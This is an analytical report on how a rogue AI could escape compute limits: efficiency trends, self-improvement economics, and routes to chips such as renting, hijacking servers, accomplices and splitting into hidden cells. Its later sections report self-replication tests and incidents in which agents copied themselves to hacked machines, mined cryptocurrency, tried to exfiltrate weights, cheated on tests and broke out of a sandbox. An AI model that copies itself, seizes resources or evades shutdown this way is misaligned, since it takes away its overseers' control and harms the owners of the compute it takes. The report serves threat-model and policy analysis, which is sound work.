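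For a rogue AI with little compute, the studies that are more pessimistic about algorithmic progress may be the most relevant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested individual innovations experimentally. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the older LSTM networks to Transformers accounted for 72% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale), and this gain grows with the size of the training run. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all algorithmic progress together might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from hardware. The group's summary in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested added less than a factor of 10 overall. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that, with the data and model size held fixed, progress is a factor of about 1.6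 per year.

If this is right, part of the well-known factor of 3 came from a one-time architecture change whose benefit grew with the size of training runs. Someone limited to a small cluster would have benefited less from it, and can't assume another such change will come when expected.

### Memory and compute per task

All of these rates are for training compute, and the memory needed should shrink more slowly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that for a given compute budget a model does best with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer follows this rule, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so cutting compute by a factor of 9 cuts the number of parameters, and with it the memory, only by a factor of 3. By the same logic, yearly reductions in training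 compute by factors of 3, 6 and 16 become reductions in memory by factors of 1.7, 2.4 and 4.

Developers can beat this rule by training a small model on far more text than recommended, or on a larger model's outputs. Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released in July 2025, scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A 35-billion-parameter model it released seven months later scores 144.9. The memory needed for roughly the same score fell by a factor of almost 7 in seven months, which would be a factor of about 25 per year. This shows that memory can fall much faster than under the square-root rule, though one pair of models with wide error bars is too little to extrapolate from.

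Prices give some evidence about compute per task, although they also reflect competition and cheaper chips. The MIRI post calculates that the price per token at a given ability fell by a factor of 37 to 82 a year, depending on the averaging method. Newer models use more tokens, however, so Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), calculated the price of running a whole benchmark, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a given score. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining factor was about 3 a year. Byrnes thinks most of that comes from distillation.

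Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with more expensive models. A rogue AI that has to outdo the newest defensive systems may therefore need more hardware every year, while one that needs only a fixed skill, such as breaking into poorly protected servers, should need less and less.

### How soon anyone can run it

Open-weight models offer a more direct measure. When an open model matches an earlier closed one, anyone with the hardware can run a model that capable, including a rogue AI that never had the closed model's weights. Epoch AI once estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months on average. The average lag since January 2026 has been four months, with a gap of 8 points on the capabilities index.

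Open models probably lag by more than four months on the skills that matter here. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that speed 8 points would take about seven months. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

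The lag for a single gaming card isn't much longer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, an Nvidia card that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model of February 2026 scores about the same on the capabilities index as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the frontier model of March 2025, a lag of eleven months. The Alibaba model's weights take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so they fit in the card's 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer. One card also has little memory for the long contexts that agents use.

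### The escape time

These rates matter because they limit how long a shortage of chips can hold a rogue AI back. Suppose that it needs *R* chips today for whatever it is trying to do, that it can get only *C* chips, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it needs *R*/*g*ᵗ chips. This equals *C* when

*t* = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 chips but has a single server with 8. The ratio is 125, and its natural logarithm is 4.83. The table divides 4.83 by the natural logarithm of each estimated rate.

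| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Years from 1,000 chips to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training compute, same data and model size | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute | 3 | 4.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute | 6 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | Training compute, catching up | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Training compute, catching up | 60 | 1.2 |
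| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a benchmark run | 5–10 | 2.1–3.0 |
| *The Price of Progress*, open models, without hardware gains | Price of a benchmark run | 3 | 4.4 |

The training rows apply directly only to an AI that wants to train a successor. For an AI that wants to run more copies, the price rows are a better guide. The memory needed may follow the square-root rule, which would double the times in the training rows. If the compute needed for training falls 3-fold a year, the memory would then take 8.8 years to shrink 125-fold.

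Tighter controls also add only a modest delay here, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of hardware needed to hardware held. Holding the AI to 8 chips instead of 80 adds 2.1 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, 1.3 years at a factor of 6, and 10 months at a factor of 16. If the AI also collects more chips, the two rates multiply. If it doubles its stock every year while the requirement falls threefold, the ratio shrinks sixfold a year, and the AI has enough hardware in 2.7 years instead of 4.4.

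The formula assumes that the AI benefits from every improvement, which is less certain than the table makes it look. A fixed set of weights doesn't become more efficient when another company finds a better training method. To gain more than quantization and faster software offer, the AI would have to train a smaller successor, or download an open-weight model and trust it with part of the work. For an AI in hiding, 1.7 years is therefore closer to a fast case than to the expected one, at least while people publish their methods and the AI isn't making large gains itself.

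### How low could it go?

The formula has no lower limit, so under it the requirement could fall to a thousandth of a chip. Researchers usually look at the human brain to guess where the fall might end. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. An H100 data-center chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, so one chip has the raw speed for a human-level mind by the first figure, while the second figure would require 500,000 chips.

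Byrnes gives a lower estimate in his 2025 essay *Brain in a box in a basement*, where he argues that a single consumer chip may be enough. He expects this of a later kind of AI, not of language models. Like a person, it would learn for itself instead of absorbing a huge body of text, and he thinks it would need very little compute to go from a random starting state to general intelligence. Such an AI could retrain itself from scratch on hardware that millions of people own, so keeping chips away from it would be almost impossible.

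One objection is that an estimate in FLOP per second leaves out memory. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte per synapse, that is 100 TB, or more than 3,000 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Many synapses may be redundant, so the true requirement could be far smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Another objection is that the brain shows only that an efficient design exists. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and human or AI engineers would still have to work out how to build one.

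Byrnes's view of recent progress also gives reason to doubt that today's models will shrink that far. He thinks researchers working on a given kind of AI quickly come close to the best efficiency it allows, and he estimates that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He calls the history of language models weak evidence for this view. If he is right, a rogue language model would need much more hardware than one consumer chip, at least until someone, perhaps the AI itself, invented the kind of system that replaces language models.

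## Could an AI confined to modest hardware still improve itself?

An AI with a few servers could probably reduce the compute it needs to run and become a little more capable. Whether it could keep improving at an accelerating rate depends on what limits AI research. If the main limit is the amount of thinking researchers can do, a few hundred chips would allow a lot of progress, because they might do as much thinking as the staff of all the frontier companies. If the main limit is experiments, the AI would lack the chips to run enough of them. Economists have modelled both cases, but there is little data for choosing between them, and nearly all of it comes from companies with huge numbers of chips.

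### Research that speeds itself up

The standard model tracks the efficiency of AI algorithms, *A*. When *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this formula for its growth:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *R*^λ

Here *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The two exponents combine into the returns parameter *r*:

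*r* = λ / (1 − φ)

Roughly, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(φ + λ − 1). Growth accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.

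For example, suppose the first doubling takes a year and researchers never duplicate work. If *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes a year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last (12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months), and infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. Real software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add a limit on how far it can improve.

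In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a report on this question for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a follow-up, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson says he thinks the returns to software research are comfortably high enough for an explosion, as long as a lack of chips for experiments doesn't prevent it. Others are less confident. According to Whitfill and Wu, an earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns could be that high, but the evidence was mixed and imperfect.

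*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year at the leading companies, which puts *r* at the threshold of 1. The table below converts the paper's other estimates of efficiency growth into *r* in the same way, and shows how long the next doubling would take if the last one took 12 months.

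| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | *r* | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small runs | 1.5× | 0.37 | 39 months |
| Pre-training, frontier-size runs | 2.5× | 0.83 | 14 months |
| Pre-training, standard estimate | 3× | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 | 11 months |
| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 8 months |

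An AI with a few servers could train only small models, so the first row may apply to it. The first two rows reflect Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* represents algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvements in algorithms add nothing unless the AI gets more compute.

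Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the companies looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they had the chips to use them. An AI with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups do today. In that case, its *r* could be well above 0.37. Nobody has put nearly as much effort into finding such methods as the companies have put into large runs, so the historical data can't settle the question.

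All these rates are for training, but in the growth model each gain in efficiency must produce more working researchers. A better training recipe does that only after the AI has used it to train a new model.

### When experiments run short

The growth model so far treats research as pure thinking. Real AI research also needs experiments, and these take compute. Economists usually describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function. Let *L* be the amount of thinking, *K* the compute for experiments, and *Y* the speed of progress. With equal weights on the two inputs,

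*Y* = [½ *K*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. More thinking can raise *Y* only up to a limit when σ is below 1, but there is no limit when σ is 1 or more.

Suppose *K* stays at 1 while *L* rises from 1 to a million, as it might if a company suddenly had a million times as much AI labour.

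| Elasticity σ | Speed of progress with a millionfold *L* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 24× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 109× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 1,000× | none |
| 2.58 | about 320,000× | none |

Small changes in σ near 1 make a large difference, so the debate focuses on its value. Epoch AI has argued that σ is probably low enough to stop an explosion early. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that at that value a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

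Forethought's Davidson has several objections to applying elasticity estimates from factories to AI research. The underlying studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of 2, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days.

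Davidson's best argument is that a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments as algorithms improve, because an experiment on a model of a given ability needs less compute. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than the largest training runs, though it doesn't show that they can learn from experiments a million times smaller.

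Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, where an explosion means that effective training compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. His estimate is for a leading company with a huge stock of chips, so the chance should be lower for an AI with a few thousand.

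### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected figures on wages, headcount, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred how easily chips and staff can substitute for each other from how much a company increases its chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to staff. A larger increase means easier substitution.

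When they measured the second input as ordinary research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. Chips had become far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee had risen steeply. They then measured the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. This gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Training runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still paid for them. The first estimate implies that an AI could easily replace experiments with thinking, while the second implies that more thinking wouldn't help without more frontier experiments.

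I would trust neither number very far, and the authors themselves urge caution.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company and year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated chip prices differently.

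### What AI has added to AI research so far

More recent evidence comes from companies that already use AI for much of their research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating on its own, without more chips or staff.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

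The 15% threshold assumes that *r* is 1. The same formula gives a threshold of about 7% with the table's *r* of 2.1, in which case the acceleration would already be sustaining itself, and 42% with the *r* of 0.37 for small runs. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a separate note, METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the evidence for any particular bottleneck less than overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

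Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than humans about what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. More code and better decisions have apparently not produced proportionally faster progress, as one would expect if experiments or some other input were limiting it.

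OpenAI's spending suggests that using more compute for AI reasoning is still worthwhile. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If OpenAI believed experiments were its only bottleneck, it would be unlikely to divert compute from them.

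These figures describe companies where AI helps human researchers, which a rogue AI wouldn't have. Having no human researchers helps it in one way, because its entire workforce grows whenever it becomes more efficient. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. Research in such a model stops completely if nobody does those tasks. A rogue AI would therefore have to do every essential task itself or pay people to do the ones it couldn't.

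### One pool of chips

A rogue AI also has to divide its chips between thinking and experiments. Suppose it has 1,000 H100e, while a large laboratory's researchers do as much thinking as 7,500 people. At 15 human-equivalents per chip, the laboratory's thinking would take 500 H100e. If its experiments used 35% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, they would take about 610,000. Dean forecast that the leading company would use 35% of its compute for experiments at the end of 2027, and 5% to 10% to run its AI researchers.

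The table uses the same equal-weights formula, with the laboratory's research speed set to 1. In each row, the rogue AI divides its chips optimally for that elasticity. The last column shows how much the rogue AI's efficiency improves in a year when the laboratory's efficiency triples.

| Elasticity σ | Chips for thinking | Chips for experiments | Research speed | Efficiency gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
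| 0.5 | 28 | 972 | 1/320 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1/35 | 3% |
| 2.58 | nearly all | almost none | about 2/3 | 100% |

If experiments and thinking are hard to substitute for each other, the AI gets almost nowhere by itself. It would put nearly all its chips into experiments and still have about 600 times fewer than the laboratory. If they are as easy to substitute as the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, a shortage of chips would hardly slow it down. Few people would defend that last result literally, since an AI that never ran an experiment couldn't find out which of its ideas work.

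The calculation assumes that an hour of experiments is equally useful in both places. This overestimates the AI's progress if it needs to test ideas near the scale of a frontier model, because 1,000 chips can't run those tests in a reasonable time. It underestimates the AI's progress if the AI is only trying to improve a small model, for which 1,000 chips are plenty.

### Would developers pull ahead?

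Even an AI that improves steadily might fall behind everyone else. In the middle row of the table, the laboratory's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year while the rogue AI's improve by 3%. The laboratory also buys more chips and can use its own AI systems for the same research. On this view, confining a rogue AI to modest hardware is enough, because systems that people still control would soon outclass it and could help find it.

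One weakness of this argument is that the AI doesn't have to make its own discoveries. It can read published papers, download open-weight models or break into a laboratory's files. Stealing a finished training recipe would let it skip the experiments behind the recipe. Epoch AI estimates that such experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The final training run would still need far more compute than a few servers provide, so the AI would have to use the recipe on a smaller model.

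Some useful discoveries also come from very small experiments. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *Recursive self-improvement*, an investor newsletter by metacriticcapital that quotes a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the time as 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. At 3 minutes a run, one such server can test 480 ideas a day. But the record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, and the model is about 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K2.6.

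AI agents can also find ways to train models faster through small experiments. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post by bhavsarpratik on a personal website, describes an agent that made about 700 attempts to speed up the training of a GPT-2-level model. Twenty of them worked, and together they cut the training time by 11%. The improvements also held on a model twice as deep, which is modest evidence that results from small experiments can carry over to larger models.

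In METR's test of agents on a similar task, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying human experts. That budget covers both running the agent and its experiments. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $3,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about six days. METR's curve of gains against spending comes from a single run, and newer models will probably get further. Still, it suggests that a rogue AI could use up the easy improvements within a week or so on such a server, after which progress would depend on harder ideas that today's agents rarely find.

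The AI could also improve without training a new model from scratch. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite their own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) and systems that fine-tune themselves, adjusting their existing weights with a little extra training on data they generate. Changing the harness takes almost no compute, and fine-tuning takes far less than training a new model. The AI can check many of these changes quickly, without large experiments.

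Such gains have limits, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" rather than endless acceleration. If a chip already reaches 65% of its advertised arithmetic speed, as in Epoch AI's fit to test runs of Kimi K2.5, better software can speed up the arithmetic by at most a factor of about 1.5. Parts of the work that the AI can't improve also limit the total gain. If two steps each use half of the compute and the AI cuts one step's compute to zero, the total falls only by half.

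An escaped AI might also start out ahead, because a model that copies itself out of a leading laboratory may be stronger than anything the public can use. Its developer will eventually overtake it, though this will take longer if the developer stops its own research to find out what went wrong. Open-weight models will also catch up, within about four to seven months on general benchmarks at the current pace. After that, a rogue AI that had improved little by itself could gain more by downloading one of them than by running its own experiments.

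## How could a rogue AI get hardware, and what have AI agents done so far?

A rogue AI needs chips that someone else owns or sells. Renting is probably the easiest way for it to grow from one server to several hundred, though its income would limit how much it could rent. It could get far more computing power from its developer's chips or those of a friendly state, but someone could then switch it off. In tests, AI agents have broken into poorly secured servers and installed working copies of a model on them. One agent in training used its developer's chips to mine cryptocurrency. No AI is publicly known to have kept itself running on hardware it found for itself.

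### Where the chips could come from

An AI that stays on its developer's chips has the most hardware within reach. One percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is about 17,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), enough to run about 260,000 human-equivalents at the middle estimate of 15 per H100e. The AI would have to pass off the extra copies as normal work, and it would lose the chips once somebody noticed. In 2026 METR examined whether AI systems can already start such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. It found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

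*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Palisade Research, gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for renting two H100s. At that price, an eight-chip server costs $175,000 to $280,000 a year, and 1,000 chips cost $22 million to $35 million. The AI would probably run out of money long before the cloud companies ran out of chips. It would also lose any account that a provider found suspicious and closed.

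The AI could instead misuse somebody else's account or machines at the owner's expense, but this would probably supply only a few servers at a time. Most servers on the internet have no AI chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding reachable, badly protected servers with suitable chips. Owners would also tend to notice, because a large model takes up most of a server's memory and leaves little for their own work.

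Front companies or human accomplices could buy chips for a rogue AI, as smugglers have done for buyers in China. The AI could start smaller, with gaming cards from ordinary shops or a few servers in an office, since one eight-chip server draws little power. People would have to accept the deliveries and replace broken parts, and any of them could expose the AI, so a hidden site would probably grow slowly.

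Some people might host a rogue AI willingly. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. Some see this as performance art, and others believe computation can never be unsafe. A state could offer far more chips than any private host, but the AI would then depend on a government that could switch it off and would probably expect something in return.

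### Could it pay its own rent?

Unlike a computer virus, a rogue AI needs an income, because someone has to pay for the chips and electricity that each running copy uses. Ball thinks this cost is the only limit on self-replication inherent to AI, and that people will have to devise most of the others.

At the estimated 120 human-equivalents per eight-chip server, each would have to bring in roughly $1,500 to $2,300 a year to cover the rent, which is very little. At the low end of the estimate, with seven human-equivalents per server, each would have to bring in $25,000 to $40,000. An AI that often fails at its tasks might not manage that.

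Competition would make it harder for rogue agents to earn money legally. Ball expects some of them to freelance on platforms such as Upwork, and he expects the price of this work to fall until it barely covers their upkeep. Customers can also buy the same work from a legal AI service. He therefore guesses that many rogue agents would turn to crime, such as theft or extortion using people's private information.

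How fast the AI could grow depends on its profit margin, assuming it pays its rent a month in advance, spends everything it earns on more servers, and always earns the same amount per server.

| Earnings per dollar of rent | Time to double its servers | Time from one server to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | never | never |
| $1.10 | 7.3 months | 6 years |
| $1.50 | 1.7 months | 17 months |
| $2.00 | 1 month | 10 months |

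The last assumption is the weakest, because the best-paid jobs and the easiest victims would run out as the AI grew. The table also shows that controls can matter a lot even if the AI can evade them by paying more. If a black market charged 10% more for chips, an AI that had earned $1.10 per dollar of rent before the markup would stop growing. If it had earned $2.00, its doubling time would only rise from a month to about five weeks.

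Ball calls self-sustaining agents "inevitable". He doesn't think that banning open-weight models or any other regulation would prevent them, because nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company in the world and some people will release such agents on purpose. But he is very unsure how many there will be. They could spread on an enormous scale if agents can work profitably on their own, but there may be few if they can't. One agent surviving on a single server would be enough to make his prediction true, but the danger depends much more on the number of agents, which controls on compute could help limit.

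### Can the sellers of compute shut it out?

In July 2023, METR proposed studying the ability of AI agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges" (quoted in Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). In November 2024, it published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale.

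One reply is that the barrier is paying for compute. Nobody can prevent all online fraud, but the AI must still spend its money on chips, and a handful of large companies own most of them. Governments can require these companies to check their customers. The AI also becomes easier to notice as it runs more copies.

A rogue AI's purchases are hard to block because it can buy in small amounts. An eight-chip server is an ordinary order for a start-up or university group, and sellers in many countries offer them. A rule covering every such server would affect a huge number of harmless customers, and countries with looser rules could attract the business. The AI could also divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate accounts and methods, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgent groups completely, even after spending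 heavily.

A model too large for one server doesn't necessarily need a special cluster either. Twenty eight-chip servers could each hold a share of the layers of a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. For every token, each server might send the next one 32 KB of intermediate results. An ordinary connection of 1 GB per second could carry about 30,000 such transfers a second. If the system reached half that rate, and the model used a quarter of its parameters for each token, the chips would run at about a quarter of their arithmetic capacity. This would waste hardware and delay each answer, but it would probably work.

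Governments could probably keep a rogue AI from getting several percent of the world's chips, but keeping it from getting a few dozen servers would be much harder. How much those servers matter depends on whether the leading companies keep outpacing the rogue AI. If governments have halted those companies' AI development because AI has become too dangerous, the rogue AI no longer has a faster competitor, and it has no employees for inspectors to question. Governments that can enforce a halt could also restrict the rogue AI's supply of chips much more tightly, though perhaps not completely.

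### What agents have managed in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the longest series of measurements of models' ability to replicate themselves. Its test suite, RepliBench, splits replication into obtaining money and compute, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published it in 2025 and tested five frontier models on 20 families of tasks. The models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat.

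UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at simplified versions of obtaining compute and money, but worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. UK AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. That judgement is about ten months old, and newer models are considerably better.

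The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible, and each covers only one step. UK AISI therefore uses them mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate because they fail some of the steps. A model that passes every test may still fail when it has to do the steps in sequence without getting caught.

Other researchers have tested the whole sequence. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, direct access to a second machine, and it installed a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. In May 2026 Air and colleagues set a harder task. Their agents first had to break into the second machine, which ran a web application that the researchers had built with one deliberate weakness. An attempt succeeded if the copied model then answered requests. The Claude models couldn't copy their own weights,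 so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The percentages leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
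| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

All three Claude models could break in almost every time. The newer ones were much better at the ordinary system administration that followed, which involved moving a file of about 119 GB and getting the model to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest.

Copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next attack without human help. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was less reliable, with a success rate of 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If these rates were independent, it would complete all three steps about once in a thousand attempts.

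A population of hijacked copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone finds it. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers, and at 6%, about 17. The AI would probably have enough time, because copying took 30 to 60 minutes in these experiments, while a company typically takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. It would be much more likely to run short of suitable servers. The test servers had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence, they contained login details that real applications rarely expose, and the researchers told the agent where to find them.

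The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the experiment mainly as a glimpse of how AI-powered hacking tools are evolving. That seems fair, since the researchers told the agents to replicate. The evidence on whether an AI would try on its own is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. But these situations were artificial, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that UK AISI had "not yet" seen evidence of spontaneous attempts.

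### Two incidents nobody planned

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the ROME agent, reports that during training the agent used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn new coins. Nobody had asked it to do this. It also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers, and the developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. They traced the traffic to the agent by comparing the times of the alarms with their records of when it was running code.

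This is the clearest known case of an AI taking computing power for a purpose its developers hadn't chosen, though it took only chips it already had access to. Neither the task nor the instructions called for mining. The developers call such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training that rewards an agent for results. The agent may have been imitating code it had seen, so the incident doesn't show that it wanted money or would have known how to spend it on more chips. The incident does suggest that an AI can begin acquiring resources without anyone intending it.

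The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's network. METR, which investigated, counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

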